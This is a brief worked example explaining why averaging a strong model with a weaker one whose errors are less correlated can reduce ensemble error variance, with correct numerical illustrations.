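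A weaker model can be worth including if its errors differ enough from those of the other models. Suppose two strong models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.90. Replacing one of them with a weaker model whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the remaining model's, reduces this to about 0.75. If the weaker model's variance were 3, the result would be about 1.17, which is worse than using one strong model alone.
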